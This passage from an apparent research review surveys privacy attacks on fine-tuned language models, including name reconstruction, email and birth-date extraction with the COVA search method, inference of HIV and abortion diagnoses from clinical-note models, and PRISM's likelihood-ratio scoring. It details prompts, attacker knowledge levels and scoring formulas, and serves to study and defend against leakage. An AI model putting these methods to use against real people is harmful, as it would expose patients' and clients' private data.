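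Reconstruction succeeded on 18% of the court cases and inference on 70%. Both attacks used the same kind of masked record, so the gap comes from the list of candidates. The model often ranks the right name first when it is among the candidates but does not generate it unprompted. On the emails, when the right name was among the 64 candidates, the attack picked it about 70% of the time. A better way of generating candidates would therefore raise the reconstruction rate considerably, and Furukawa and Oprea later worked on this problem.

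### The 3% left under differential privacy

Differential privacy cut extraction to about 3% on the court cases and reconstruction to under 1% on all three collections. It limits leakage from each single record, so a name that occurs in many records gets less protection. Without differential privacy, the number of times a name leaked rose in proportion to how often it occurred in the training data. Some names that occurred only once also leaked, but none did with differential privacy.

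Some of the remaining 3% may not be memorized. A model trained on European court cases learns which surnames are common in them, and some of the names it invents will match real ones by chance. Discarding names that the base model also produces does not rule this out, and Lukas and colleagues had no comparison model trained on other court cases. On the court cases, 97 out of 100 names from the protected model were wrong (a precision of 3%), which is consistent with chance matches.

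The protected model never produced a real phone number from the emails, but it did produce real email addresses of about the same length in tokens. Lukas and colleagues point out that an email address, unlike a phone number, usually resembles its owner's name.

The 8.3% success rate for inference is harder to dismiss because it is eight times the rate of random guessing, in cases that the base model got wrong. An attacker with a masked record and a short list of candidates still learns something from the protected model, though the answer will usually be wrong.

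### Seven levels of attacker knowledge

An attacker who has a court record with the names masked already has a lot of information. Such text makes personal details much easier to extract, at least from pretrained models. *PII-Compass* (2024) tried over 100 prompts written by hand or by a model and recovered the right detail in under 1% of cases, compared with up to 6% when it used the exact text that preceded the detail in training.

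Furukawa and Oprea tested how much an attacker has to know when the target is a fine-tuned chat model. They gave each invented user a name that fit their gender and race, a birth date that fit their age, and a home in a US city with at least 20,000 people. The average user appeared in 2.7 medical or 2.5 legal conversations. They put the identifiers in the assistant's replies, so their rates do not apply to details that a user types and the assistant never repeats. Their main model was Qwen-2.5 with seven billion parameters. They trained all its weights for ten passes and attacked the version saved after the fifth, which had the lowest loss on held-out conversations.

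The attacker always knows the target's name and wants the email address or birth date. For Elena Marsh, the patient in the invented clinic note, the seven levels would work like this:

- *Name only*: the prompt is "The date of birth of Elena Marsh is".
- *Demographics*: the prompt adds her age, gender and race, with height and weight for patients or city and profession for legal clients.
- *Keywords*: it adds a few words on her symptoms or dispute.
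- *Summary*: it adds up to two sentences on them.
- *Format*: it imitates a reply from the training data, such as an email to a doctor, but about a generic headache.
- *Format and context*: it imitates such a reply and uses her real symptoms.
- *Redacted record*: it copies the real reply word for word up to the missing detail.

Furukawa and Oprea posted their first results in May 2026 and later revised the paper. The first version covers email addresses and birth dates and allows up to 100 guesses, while the revision adds cities and lowers the limit to 50 guesses. The table shows the share of users whose detail was among the model's 100 best guesses, before and after fine-tuning.

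| Attacker knows | Email, medical | Email, legal | Birth date, medical | Birth date, legal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name only | 5.3% → 14.7% | 5.1% → 10.8% | 0.38% → 0.57% | 0.38% → 0.23% |
| Demographics | 10.8% → 20.4% | 8.8% → 18.8% | 0.28% → 7.08% | 0% → 0% |
| Keywords | 6.0% → 17.4% | 5.0% → 12.6% | 0.25% → 0.89% | 0.19% → 1.44% |
| Summary | 6.6% → 17.3% | 4.7% → 12.9% | 0.57% → 1.41% | 0.25% → 1.24% |
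| Format | 8.3% → 18.5% | 7.1% → 19.5% | 0.38% → 0.94% | 0.31% → 1.99% |
| Format and context | 8.0% → 18.5% | 7.8% → 16.4% | 0.40% → 1.14% | 0.51% → 2.50% |
| Redacted record | 7.4% → 18.6% | 5.7% → 15.1% | 0.28% → 3.82% | 0.74% → 2.09% |

The attacker's knowledge mattered less for recovering email addresses than one might expect. In the medical data, fine-tuning raised the recovery rate by nine to eleven percentage points at every level of attacker knowledge. In the legal data, the gain was largest for an attacker who knew only what the assistant's emails looked like, and that attacker did better than one who had the redacted record.

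These rates count a correct answer anywhere in 100 guesses. With one guess, the attacker got the right email address for between 1.2% and 2.5% of users, compared with under 0.6% before fine-tuning. Even where the top 100 guesses included 18.6% of addresses, each guess had on average about a 0.2% chance of being right, so the attacker needs some other way to check the candidates, such as a leaked customer list.

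Birth dates were much harder to recover. The best guess was never right at any level, in either dataset. With only a name, the medical rate of 0.57% was close to chance, since 100 random dates spread over 60 years would include the right one 0.46% of the time.

The highest birth date rate, 7.08%, came from an attacker who knew the patient's age. Furukawa and Oprea explain that the model had learned how age relates to birth year, which is general knowledge rather than memory of anyone's birthday. An attacker could do better without the model, because someone who is 31 on a known day has one of 365 possible birth dates, and 100 random guesses would include the right one 27% of the time. If the day is uncertain by a year, they would still include it about 14% of the time. The rise from 0.28% to 3.82% with the redacted record is better evidence of memorization, because the prompt repeats the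 words that came before the date in training.

### Finding candidates the model doesn't write first

Some of the details that an attack misses are in the model but hard to extract. Suppose a model has written "12/" and gives "1" a probability of 0.6 and "3" a probability of 0.3. If the probability that the next digit is "1" is 0.1 after "12/1" and 0.5 after "12/3", then 12/11 has a total probability of 0.06 and 12/31 has 0.15. Greedy decoding never finds 12/31 because it picks the more likely "1" after "12/".

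Beam search reduces this problem by keeping a fixed number of partial answers, here 100, at every step, but an answer with an unlikely start can still drop out. Furukawa and Oprea's method, COVA, keeps more partial answers for longer. It extends each one with a small set of likely tokens, discards anything that can't be a valid date or address, and moves complete answers to a separate list. It cuts the partial answers back to the best 300 only when 500 have built up. It stops when no partial answer could still beat the worst complete answer.

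Given a summary of the patient's symptoms, COVA found 1.61% of birth dates in the medical data within 100 guesses, and beam search found 0.52%. For email addresses, the rates were 17.3% and 12.1%.

Better search also reduces what an attacker has to know to recover an email address. With the eight-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, beam search found 12.3% of email addresses within 50 guesses from the name alone and 18.0% from the redacted record. With COVA, the two rates were 19.8% and 20.0%, which suggests that the redacted record had mostly helped the weaker search find the address. Birth dates still depended on the record, with 0.1% found from the name and 3.0% from the record.

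### Which models, and how much repetition

Within the Qwen family, the 14-billion-parameter model leaked nearly twice as many birth dates as the seven-billion model. The three-billion model leaked about as many birth dates as the seven-billion model, but it produced slightly fewer correct email addresses after fine-tuning than before. Llama 3.1 leaked slightly more than Qwen, and DeepSeek's seven-billion model leaked much less than either. The comparison used all three after five training passes. DeepSeek's model fitted the conversations least well, so it may have leaked less because it learned less overall.

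Furukawa and Oprea found that repetition had no consistent effect on leakage, whereas Lukas and colleagues found that leakage rose in proportion to repetition. Lukas and colleagues counted a name whenever it appeared anywhere in the output, and some names occurred dozens of times. Furukawa and Oprea had fewer than ten repeats of any detail, and counted it only if the model linked it to the right person.

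### Cities, and answers that are likely for anyone

The revised study also tried to recover the user's city. On the legal data, with only the user's name, the top five guesses included the right city for 5% of users, and the top 50 included it for 36%. On the medical data with Llama 3.1, the top-50 rate was 13% with the name and 18% with a summary of symptoms.

Such rates are hard to interpret because some cities are likely answers for anyone. When the attacker had at most 50 guesses, fine-tuning a version of Qwen already trained to follow instructions raised the medical rate from 6.8% to 10.4% with a summary and from 7.9% to 9.3% with demographics. The largest rise, from 1.2% to 9.2%, came with the name alone. Furukawa and Oprea warn against giving this rise much weight, since the base model's score was unusually low because it often failed to list enough valid cities with that prompt.

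Popular answers are a problem for the attacker too. Every model that Furukawa and Oprea tried favoured birth dates such as 1 January and 12 December, whoever the target was. If the attacker ranks candidates by probability alone, these fill the top of the list. One way to correct for this is to subtract the score that the same candidate gets after a generic prompt, one without the target's details. In its simplest form:

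score(C) = log P(C | prompt about the target) − log P(C | generic prompt)

Suppose a model assigns these invented probabilities to two Ohio cities. After a prompt about Elena Marsh, it gives Columbus 0.060 and Toledo 0.012, so Columbus looks five times as likely. After a generic prompt about "the patient", it gives Columbus 0.058 and Toledo 0.001. Elena's details barely change the probability of Columbus, which scores ln(0.060/0.058), or 0.03. They make Toledo 12 times as probable, for a score of ln(12), or 2.5, so the corrected ranking puts Toledo first.

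The correction can also rank an unlikely candidate too high. A village whose probability rises from 0.00001 to 0.0002 scores 3.0 and would rank above Toledo, although a change that small could be noise. It is safer to list the probable candidates first and apply the correction only to those.

A high corrected score is not proof of a leak, either. If the prompt includes Elena's phone number, the area code raises Toledo in the base model too. Furukawa and Oprea's own correction compares the fine-tuned model with the base model on the same prompt. They took the 100 candidates that COVA found and reordered them by how much fine-tuning had raised each one's probability:

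LLR(C) = log P_fine-tuned(C | prompt) − log P_base(C | prompt)

With a summary of the patient's symptoms, the share of birth dates in the top ten rose from 0.09% to 0.33%. For email addresses, the share fell from 10.6% to 6.5%.

### Email addresses that follow from a name

The fall for email addresses suggests that the model had not memorized most of the addresses it got right. If it had, fine-tuning should have raised their probability more than that of the wrong ones, and the reordering should have helped. Furukawa and Oprea attribute this to the name already narrowing down the address so much that the two models differ little.

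The researchers had tried to make the email addresses hard to guess. Their program rarely used a plain first and last name and usually added digits or letters. One sample address joins a first name to six random-looking letters. Even so, when given only a name, the base model, whose training data included none of these people, produced the right address within 100 guesses for about 5% of them. That is roughly a third of the fine-tuned model's rate on the medical data.

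Memorization of individuals explains only part of the other two thirds. One program invented all the addresses, so a model trained on them can learn the program's patterns, such as where it puts the digits. The model would then also guess better for people outside the training data. Only a test on invented users left out of training could separate this effect from memorization.

The same problem is worse in real organisations. If a company gives everyone an address in the form firstname.lastname, a model trained on its emails can produce the address of an employee who appears in none of them. Luo and colleagues found that a pretrained multilingual model inferred addresses from names whether or not the person was in its training data. Even with this guessing, prompts based on a person's name recovered the right email address in only 0.06% of cases and the right phone number in fewer than 0.01%.

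### Working back from a description to a name

Furukawa and Oprea also tested the reverse task, in which the attacker has a description of a patient's symptoms or a client's dispute and wants the name. The first guess was never right. Within 100 guesses, the best success rate on the medical data was 2.4%, up from 1.6% before fine-tuning, for an attacker who knew the patient's demographics. On the legal data, the best rate was 3.0%, up from 2.1%, for an attacker who had keywords about the dispute. The scoring was lenient, because a guess counted as correct if it matched any user with a similar enough description.

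An attacker with the redacted conversation did worse, at 0.4% on the medical data and 0.2% on the legal data, almost the same as the base model. So someone who found one of these conversations with the name removed would learn almost nothing about whose it was by asking the model.

That is far below the 18% that Lukas and colleagues reached for names in court cases with a single guess. Their attack could use the text after the name, whereas Furukawa and Oprea's prompts stop where the name should begin. Lukas and colleagues' model had also trained on every word of the cases, where the average name occurred nearly five times. No study has varied these conditions one at a time, so it isn't clear which matters most.

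### What the attacker needs from the interface

Both studies assume that the attacker can see token probabilities, but many chat products return only text. For email addresses and birth dates, COVA looks at no more than 20 tokens at each step, so an interface that shows only the 20 most likely tokens would be enough.

Hiding the model's probabilities makes the attack weaker and slower but doesn't stop it, because an attacker who sees only text can ask the same question many times and collect the answers. Furukawa and Oprea included this random sampling as a baseline. With the redacted medical record, it found 5.4% of email addresses within 100 different answers, compared with 17.7% for beam search, and 0.6% of birth dates, compared with 4.0% for COVA. The gap was smaller on Llama 3.1, where sampling with only the name found 9.5% of addresses within 50 answers, about half as many as COVA found.

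## Medical records: what models trained on clinical notes reproduce

Early attempts mostly failed to recover diagnoses from BERT, a model that fills in blanks in a sentence, after it was trained on hospital notes. Models that write text have since reproduced long passages of patients' notes, and one revealed HIV and past abortions to an attacker who knew little more than an appointment reminder contains. But a copied passage or a correct diagnosis is not always a leak, because clinical notes are full of stock phrases and some diagnoses are common enough to guess.

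### Filling in blanks

Lehman, Jain and colleagues (2021), in *Does BERT Pretrained on Clinical Notes Reveal Sensitive Data?*, tested whether BERT linked patients' names to their conditions after training on clinical notes. They used about 1.2 million notes from MIMIC-III, a research database of hospital notes without patient names, and gave each patient a random name based on US census data. They then gave the trained model sentences of the form "Mr. [name] is a yo patient with [condition]", where "yo" means "year-old", and ranked the possible conditions by how well each fitted the sentence.

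With billing codes as the list of conditions, the AUROC was 0.61. Ranking the conditions by how common they were in the database, without using the model, gave 0.93.

One reason for the poor result is that only 0.3% of the sentences in the notes contain the patient's surname. The team therefore trained a second model on notes with the patient's name at the start of every sentence, but the AUROC rose only to 0.62. They trained a third model only on sentences that paired a name with a condition. Its best AUROC was 0.78, on a different list of conditions, which software had extracted from the notes. Ranking that list by frequency again gave 0.93.

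Lehman and colleagues also trained a classifier to predict, from BERT's internal representation of a name and a condition, whether that patient had the condition. It reached an AUROC of 0.92 on the billing codes, but 0.93 when they left the name out, so it had learned which conditions were common and nothing about individual patients.

BERT can generate text, though of poor quality, if a program keeps replacing words until a passage forms. Lehman and colleagues produced passages this way with a BERT trained on clinical notes. Of the sentences that contained both a patient's name and a condition, 23.5% named a condition the patient had. The rate was 12.2% for a standard BERT not trained on the notes, and 4.2% for the model trained on notes with a name in every sentence, which should have leaked the most. They call these results inconclusive.

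They also warned that models built to write text, such as GPT-2, might memorize more. An attacker can give such a model the opening of a note and read memorized text directly in the continuation. Fine-tuning a model like BERT can rule out this attack completely. Xia, Sedova and colleagues (2025) explain in *Exploring prompts to elicit memorization in masked language model-based named entity recognition* that developers who fine-tune BERT to label names in a text replace the part that predicts words with one that predicts labels. Nobody can then prompt the model to reproduce a training note, although its confidence in a label may still reveal that a name was in its training data.

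### Ten thousand inpatient records

In *Memorization in Large Language Models in Medicine Prevalence Characteristics and Implications* (2025, revised 2026), Li, Qian and colleagues fine-tuned two text-generating models, each with eight billion parameters, on the records of 10,000 patients whom Yale New Haven Health had admitted through its emergency department. The models were Meta's Llama 3 and Med-Llama-3, a version already trained on medical text. Each record contained the history of present illness, which is the doctor's account of the current problem, along with its date and laboratory results. The models learned to list the patient's diagnoses. The team used LoRA and kept the version with the lowest loss on held-out records. Fine-tuning raised the share of new patients for whom Llama 3's first diagnosis was right from 48.6% to 54.8%.

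To measure copying, Li and colleagues gave each model the first 50 to 500 tokens of a training record and had it generate up to 500 more. They counted a record as memorized if the output contained at least 30 consecutive tokens from the rest of that record. The table shows the share of memorized records before and after fine-tuning.

| Tokens in the prompt | Llama 3 | Med-Llama-3 |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.00% → 2.29% | 0.00% → 4.63% |
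| 100 | 0.08% → 3.89% | 0.06% → 7.53% |
| 200 | 0.69% → 17.26% | 1.03% → 22.27% |
| 300 | 4.17% → 23.82% | 5.18% → 25.88% |
| 500 | 7.24% → 28.17% | 8.82% → 30.52% |

The models had not seen these private records before fine-tuning, so the 7% to 9% they matched with the longest prompts must be text that is predictable from the prompt, perhaps because the record repeats itself. Fine-tuning added 21 to 22 percentage points, which is a large effect, but it requires an attacker who already has 500 tokens of the patient's record. With a 50-token prompt, the rate was under 5%. Under the stricter requirement of 50 matching tokens, neither model exceeded 6% at any prompt length.

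The models copied text from the notes, which were their input. This is surprising if the loss was computed only on the diagnoses, because Szep and colleagues found that fine-tuning hardly increased the recovery of names that appeared only in inputs. If the loss was computed on the whole record, as it is in some fine-tuning software, training directly raised the probability of the notes, and the two results don't conflict.

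Stopping training at the usual point, when accuracy on new patients peaks, prevented only part of the memorization. Med-Llama-3's accuracy improved until the seventh pass over the data, but its memorization had already risen sharply by the third or fourth. Three more passes after the seventh raised the share of memorized records from 7.5% to 11.6%, measured with 100-token prompts, and made the diagnoses worse. A hospital could avoid the earlier rise only by stopping sooner and giving up some accuracy.

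### The identifiers in the output

Li and colleagues also searched for protected health information in 10,000 outputs of the fine-tuned Llama 3, one for each training patient. They ran detection software and checked every hit by hand against the patient's record. The manual check confirmed 3,192 items: 2,212 dates and ages, 901 names and 79 locations.

The total overstates what an attacker would gain. In the paper's invented example, the name belongs to a doctor who signed a scan report, so some of the 901 names probably belong to staff rather than patients. Most ages are not identifiers under HIPAA. The manual check confirmed only that an item was in the record, so an item already given in the prompt could pass. There is also no matching total for the model before fine-tuning.

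For a closer look, the team read 200 outputs, chosen at random from those that overlapped substantially with the patient's record. They found 98 pieces of potentially sensitive information that were not standard identifiers:

- 34 about the patient's family, nearly all of them statements such as "the daughter provided medical history"
- 29 laboratory findings
- 19 histories of drug, alcohol or tobacco use
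- 9 names or locations of hospitals and doctors
- 7 medications

The histories of substance use could clearly harm someone if an attacker linked them to a person, while a remark that a daughter was present usually could not. The rate of 98 in 200 doesn't apply to the other outputs, because the team selected these 200 for their overlap with the records.

The reviewers found another 30 identifiers that the software had missed. Of these, 23 were the patient's gender, which is not on HIPAA's list. The 19 histories of substance use are the more serious problem for a hospital that relies on de-identification, because software that removes identifiers would leave them in the training data.

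### What survives further training

Hospitals often start from a model that someone else already trained on medical text. Li and colleagues found that much of what such a model memorized survives fine-tuning. They tested Meditron-7B, which was trained on clinical guidelines and research abstracts, before and after fine-tuning it on medical exam questions. They prompted both versions with 500-token excerpts from the guidelines and collected every 50-token passage that either one copied. Both versions copied 87% of these passages. The overlap was 72% with 50-token prompts, and between 50% and 76% for the research abstracts.

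All of this text was public, so the 87% is not a rate for patient notes. The team read 400 passages that the model had copied from the guidelines, and 192 were the same website disclaimer, which appeared many times in the training data. A sentence from one patient's record may be less likely to stay memorized.

Models copy clinical notes heavily after continued pretraining on them. Me-LLaMA, a medical model with 13 billion parameters built from Llama 2, was trained on the MIMIC-III notes. Given 50 tokens of a note, it copied at least 30 more in 15.3% of cases, compared with 0.1% for Llama 2. The notes contained no patient names, so the copying alone does not reveal whose they were.

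### From public facts to an appointment reminder

Ronaghi and colleagues tested attackers who know a patient but have never seen the patient's notes. Their model was Qwen3.5-9B, after continued pretraining on the family-medicine notes with names left in. Every patient had at least one of six sensitive diagnoses or histories: anxiety, depression, bipolar disorder, post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD), HIV or an abortion. The attacker had one of six levels of knowledge:

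- *Public facts*: age, gender, marital status, occupation and number of children.
- *Name*: the public facts and the patient's name.
- *Medications*: the same, with part of the patient's medication list. The researchers removed any drug that would give away the diagnosis.
- *Appointment details*: name, birth date, date of the last visit, the provider's name and the location of the practice.
- *Chief complaint*: the appointment details and the reason for the visit.
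- *History*: the same, with the doctor's account of the present illness.

A pharmacist or home carer might know a patient's medications. Billing staff, household members or anyone who has seen an appointment reminder could know appointment details.

At each level, the model wrote a clinical note about the patient, and the researchers measured what share of it consisted of runs of 30 or more tokens copied from that patient's training notes. This share averaged 4.8% with public facts and 85.6% with the history, and it rose most between the medications and the appointment details. With the appointment details, 95.9% of the generated notes contained at least one copied passage. Those notes drew on an average of 2.8 different notes about the same patient, so the details of one visit were enough for the model to reproduce text from other visits.

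The second measure was whether the generated note revealed the diagnosis in any wording. The table shows the AUROC for patients in the training data.

| Attacker knows | Anxiety | Depression | Bipolar | PTSD | Abortion | HIV |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public facts | 0.52 | 0.45 | 0.55 | 0.56 | 0.51 | 0.58 |
| Name | 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.59 | 0.54 | 0.61 | 0.55 |
| Medications | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.66 | 0.51 | 0.62 | 0.67 |
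| Appointment details | 0.67 | 0.58 | 0.78 | 0.68 | 0.91 | 0.82 |
| Chief complaint | 0.63 | 0.52 | 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.95 | 0.81 |
| History | 0.66 | 0.58 | 0.73 | 0.66 | 0.89 | 0.75 |

Public facts gave results close to chance. The name and medications raised the average slightly, to 0.57 and 0.59, but results for matched patients outside the training data were within 0.02 or 0.03 of these values. Most of the gain therefore came from clues in the prompt, such as drugs that patients with a condition often take for something else.

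With the appointment details, patients in the training data scored 0.29 higher than the matched outsiders for abortion and 0.32 higher for HIV. For HIV, the model did no better than chance on patients whose notes it had never seen. The HIV comparison is less reliable than the others because the proportions of men and women differed noticeably between the patients with HIV inside and outside the training data. Results for depression stayed close to chance at every level.

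Prompting the model with more of the note increased copying but did not help the attacker find the diagnosis. The researchers had excluded patients whose complaint or history mentioned the diagnosis, so the added text was always about something else. That text may have led the model to copy the rest of the same visit's note instead of text from the visits where the diagnosis came up.

### How many patients the attack exposes

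The AUROC of 0.82 for HIV doesn't show that the attack works on most patients, because the calculation includes only the generated notes that refer to HIV. With the appointment details, 62 of the 200 notes did. The published rates imply that the model disclosed HIV for 31 of the 91 patients who had it and for none of those who didn't. It disclosed an abortion for 58 of the 101 patients who had had one and for one patient who hadn't. The attacker would have missed two-thirds of the patients with HIV but could have relied heavily on each disclosure, at least within this test group.

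OpenAI's GPT-5 classified each generated note by whether it disclosed the diagnosis. It too often inferred a diagnosis from symptoms alone, so the researchers reviewed all 1,084 positive classifications based only on symptoms and overturned 890. The results here use the corrected classifications.

### A predictive value of 0.98, corrected for prevalence

With the appointment details, 98% of the abortions that the model disclosed were real. This positive predictive value applies to a test group in which 50.5% of the patients had had an abortion, compared with 7.79% in the full training cohort.

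To convert the figure, start with 49 correct disclosures for every false one, which is what 0.98 means. In the training cohort, fewer patients can produce a correct disclosure and more can produce a false one:

correct: 49 × (7.79 / 50.5) = 7.56

false: 1 × (92.21 / 49.5) = 1.86

predictive value: 7.56 / (7.56 + 1.86) = 0.80

So about one disclosure in five would be wrong, assuming the model would disclose abortions at the same rates in the whole cohort as in the test group.

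The estimate is also imprecise because it depends on a single false disclosure. The 95% confidence interval for the original value runs from 0.91 to 1.00, and a value of 0.91 would fall to 0.46 in the training cohort. Abortion would probably be even less common on a practice's full patient list, because the cohort included only patients with a sensitive diagnosis. If 2% of the patients on the full list had had an abortion, about half of the disclosures would be false.

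Small counts can also make an ineffective attack look perfect. With only public facts, the attack had a predictive value of 1.00 for HIV, based on just three disclosures. The AUROC with the same information was 0.58, which the researchers could not distinguish from guessing.

### Stock phrases and copied-forward text

Much of what the model copied was not private. With the appointment details, 36% of the copied tokens were template text, such as section headings or "negative for chest pain, shortness of breath". The share was about 87.5% in the review of systems, a checklist of symptoms that doctors often fill in with standard wording. In the history of present illness and the past medical history, most of the copied text revealed something about the patient.

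Some text that isn't a template, such as a standard description of type 2 diabetes, also appears in many patients' notes. Ronaghi and colleagues searched the whole training set for each copied passage and found that 45% occurred in more than one patient's notes and nearly 5% in the notes of over 8,000 patients. A model can produce such a passage without having memorized anything about the patient in the prompt.

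A passage that appears in many patients' notes can still leak private information. "Major depressive disorder, single episode" is standard wording, but it discloses a diagnosis if the model writes it about a named patient who has the disorder. Counting only passages unique to one patient would miss this, so the researchers measured disclosed diagnoses separately.

Text that doctors copy forward between visits, by contrast, is often private. Of the passages the model reproduced that were both revealing and unique to one patient, 37.5% appeared in more than one of that patient's notes. Ronaghi and colleagues conclude that copying forward probably increases memorization. The percentage alone isn't enough to establish this, because it might be just as high among passages the model never reproduced.

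Better evidence comes from tests that compare details by how often they occur in the training data. *On the Effectiveness of Membership Inference in Targeted Data Extraction* (2025) tested this with phone numbers, giving fine-tuned models the text that came before each number. A Llama model with one billion parameters completed 33.5% of the numbers that appeared once in its training data, and a Qwen model with 1.5 billion completed 44.8%. The Qwen model completed over 94% of the numbers that appeared five times. Bossy and colleagues also found much more copying of repeated medical records. A clinic could therefore reduce the risk by removing passages copied forward from earlier notes before training, and would lose little medical information.

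### Conditions that favoured the attacker

Ronaghi and colleagues' experiment probably produced more leakage because the notes still contained names, birth dates and visit dates, and the attacker used these details to point the model to a patient. The researchers acknowledge that a model trained on de-identified notes may leak less.

The model had also trained for longer than most developers would choose. Its loss on held-out patients rose from 0.409 after the first pass over the notes to 0.420 after the second and 0.447 after the third, while its loss on the training notes kept falling. The leakage results come from the model after the third pass. A developer who follows the usual rule of choosing the model with the lowest held-out loss would have used the one from the first pass. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues' experiments suggest that this model would have memorized less, but how much less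 is unknown for these notes.

The prompts changed in format as well as content. At the first three levels, they gave the attacker's facts as background information, followed by the words "patient note:". From the appointment-details level onwards, they looked like the opening of the patient's latest note and ended where the note's next section began. Some of the jump at that level may therefore come from matching the format of the training data. A relative with an appointment reminder would know the facts but not necessarily the layout of the practice's notes.

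Finally, the model had no further training as a chat assistant. Such training might stop it from continuing notes, or might make it more likely to answer questions about a patient. Ronaghi and colleagues present their results as evidence that serious leakage can happen, not as an estimate of how much other clinical models leak.

### Models of coded health records

Hospitals also store diagnoses, drugs, procedures and test results as standard codes. Some models learn from sequences of these codes, without free text or names, to predict what will happen to a patient next. Developers usually train these models from scratch rather than fine-tuning a language model, but an attacker can prompt them with part of a patient's history in the same way.

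Tonekaboni, Fallahpour and colleagues (2025), in *An Investigation of Memorization Risk in Healthcare Foundation Models*, tested EHRMamba2, a model trained on the de-identified hospital database MIMIC-IV. They illustrate the difference between medical inference and memorization with a 36-year-old patient who has tuberculosis. A good model should suggest tuberculosis if the prompt mentions weight loss and a cough. If the prompt mentions only high blood pressure and knee pain, the model should not suggest tuberculosis just because this patient's record was in the training data.

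The team prompted the model with a patient's age or with the first 10, 20 or 50 codes of the record, after removing codes directly related to the condition being tested. They checked whether the histories it generated included an infectious disease, substance abuse or a mental health condition from a list of stigmatised diagnoses. The AUROC was between 0.55 and 0.62 with age alone, and between 0.72 and 0.75 with 50 codes.

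The researchers flagged a patient as having a condition when it appeared in more than 30% of the generated histories. With 50 codes, this identified only 2% of the patients with an infectious disease, 8% of those with substance abuse and 11% of those with a mental health condition. Between 41% and 72% of the flags were correct.

The rise from 0.55 to 0.75 is weak evidence of memorization, because a model that has learned general medical patterns also does better with more information. In one flagged case, the prompt included a very low count of CD8 cells, a type of immune cell, and the model predicted HIV, which a doctor might also have suspected. Another case is harder to explain. The prompt described a 48-year-old with a history of falls whom the emergency department soon discharged, and the model predicted alcohol abuse in 31% of the histories.

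To test whether the model had memorized a patient or learned a general pattern, Tonekaboni and colleagues changed the patient's age and ran the prompt again. They reasoned that a memorized prediction should no longer hold at other ages. In the two cases they show in detail, hepatitis C and alcohol abuse, the prediction stayed much the same for people of similar age, which suggests a general pattern. However, the test can miss memorization, because a distinctive sequence of codes might lead a model to reproduce a patient's record whatever age the prompt gives.

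Their other tests also found little leakage. Membership inference scores for patients inside and outside the training data overlapped almost completely, even with 1,024 tokens of each record. The team then tested patients with a diagnosis or procedure that occurred only once in the training data, since they are the easiest to identify. Two rare codes led the model to predict a sensitive condition with high probability, but each code nearly implies that condition on its own. One was dependence on sedatives, which led to a prediction of substance abuse.

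The diagnosis test had no comparison with patients outside the training data. Stibbe, Placidi and colleagues (2026) added that comparison in *Constructing and Validating Memorisation Audits for EHR Foundation Models*. They trained a small model (49.5 million parameters) on the coded records of 228,508 MIMIC-IV patients. They then tested it on 600 patients with depression, half of them from the training data, using prompts with just enough codes to single out each patient. Depression appeared in 16.4% of the continuations for the training patients and 16.8% for the others, so membership in the training data made no difference. However, the prompts were short and depression often comes up much later in a record, so this attack could have missed something the model had memorized.

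Stibbe, Placidi and colleagues therefore trained another model with a random label, A or B, at the end of each patient's record. Nothing in a medical history predicts the label, so a model can predict it only by memorizing it. The AUROC for predicting the label was 0.549 for patients in the training data and 0.500 for other patients. When they trained a model on only 1,000 patients until it badly overfitted, the AUROC for those patients reached 1.000, which shows that the test can detect strong memorization.

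In *Synthetic EHR Generators Should Be Audited Like LLMs* (2026), Stibbe, Ramnarayan and Faisal show that such an overfitted model also reproduces its training patients' medical codes almost perfectly, given enough of the preceding record. They also warn that an average close to chance can hide a few badly exposed patients. The large model showed few signs of such a group, since it rarely assigned high confidence to the right label.

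Ronaghi and colleagues may have found different results because their model was about 180 times larger and was trained on notes containing names and copied-forward passages, which coded records lack. A hospital that finds little leakage from a model trained on its coded records should still test any model trained on its notes.

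## Inferring an undisclosed condition from a few known facts

Ronaghi and colleagues recovered diagnoses most reliably when the prompt identified the patient by name, birth date and last appointment. In *Fragments to Facts*, Rosenblatt, Han and colleagues (2025) studied an attacker who prompts the model with only a few medical facts. For example, the attacker might learn from social media that a person has high blood pressure and takes beta blockers, then try to infer whether their medical notes also mention osteoporosis. An insurer could use the answer to deny them cover.

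### What the attacker needs

The attacker has roughly 4 to 30 short facts about a patient, such as diagnoses, drugs and symptoms, in no particular order. They write a prompt stating that the patient's medical summary contains these facts and also the suspected condition, which comes last. They then read the probability the model assigns to that condition, without having the model generate any text.

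This requires access to token probabilities and to a comparison model fine-tuned on similar records that exclude this patient's. An outsider would struggle to build that model because few people can get hundreds of other patients' notes.

The attacker also needs reason to believe that the patient's record was in the training data. Otherwise, a high probability for a condition may only reflect how common it is among people with similar records. Rosenblatt and colleagues give the example of Jane Doe, who has osteoarthritis. Even if people with osteoarthritis are more likely to smoke, that doesn't show that she smokes.

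### The likelihood-ratio test

The simpler of their two attacks divides the fine-tuned model's probability for the condition by the comparison model's:

ℓ = p_target / p_comparison

Suppose the fine-tuned model gives osteoporosis a probability of 0.006 and the comparison model gives it 0.002, so the ratio is 3. If osteoporosis is common among people with high blood pressure, both probabilities rise and the effect largely cancels out in the ratio. The attacker flags every condition whose ratio exceeds a chosen threshold.

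The method comes from the Neyman-Pearson lemma, a result in statistics. When the probabilities under two hypotheses are known exactly, a threshold on their ratio detects the most true cases for any given false positive rate. The attack only approximates this test. It uses one model of each kind, so the ratio also reflects chance differences between the two training sets. If the clinic's notes mention osteoporosis twice as often as the comparison notes, the ratio may rise for every patient.

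### How PRISM adds a prior

PRISM, the other attack, adds a third probability, p_world, which is the average from several general models not fine-tuned on either set of notes. It indicates how strongly the known facts suggest the condition when a model has only general knowledge.

The attacker starts with a prior, β, for the probability that the patient's record was in the training data, and updates it using the ratio:

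π = βℓ / (βℓ + (1 − β)/ℓ)

PRISM then treats p_world as a mixture of two cases, one with the record in the training data and one without it. Solving for the case with the record gives the score:

score = (p_world − (1 − π) × p_comparison) / π

With a prior of 0.5 and a ratio of 3, π is 0.9. If p_comparison is 0.002 and p_world is 0.001, the score is 0.0009. A rare condition with the same ratio but probabilities 100 times smaller scores 100 times lower, so PRISM can avoid false alarms from rare terms whose ratio is high only because both probabilities are tiny.

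Rosenblatt and colleagues acknowledge that the derivation relies on several rough assumptions. As π approaches 1, the score approaches p_world, which comes from models that never trained on the patient's record, so a high score may then mean only that the condition is plausible. The score can also fall as the evidence gets stronger. If p_world is 0.004 in the example above, a ratio of 1, which is no evidence, gives a score of 0.0060, while a ratio of 3 gives 0.0042.

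### The medical and legal tests

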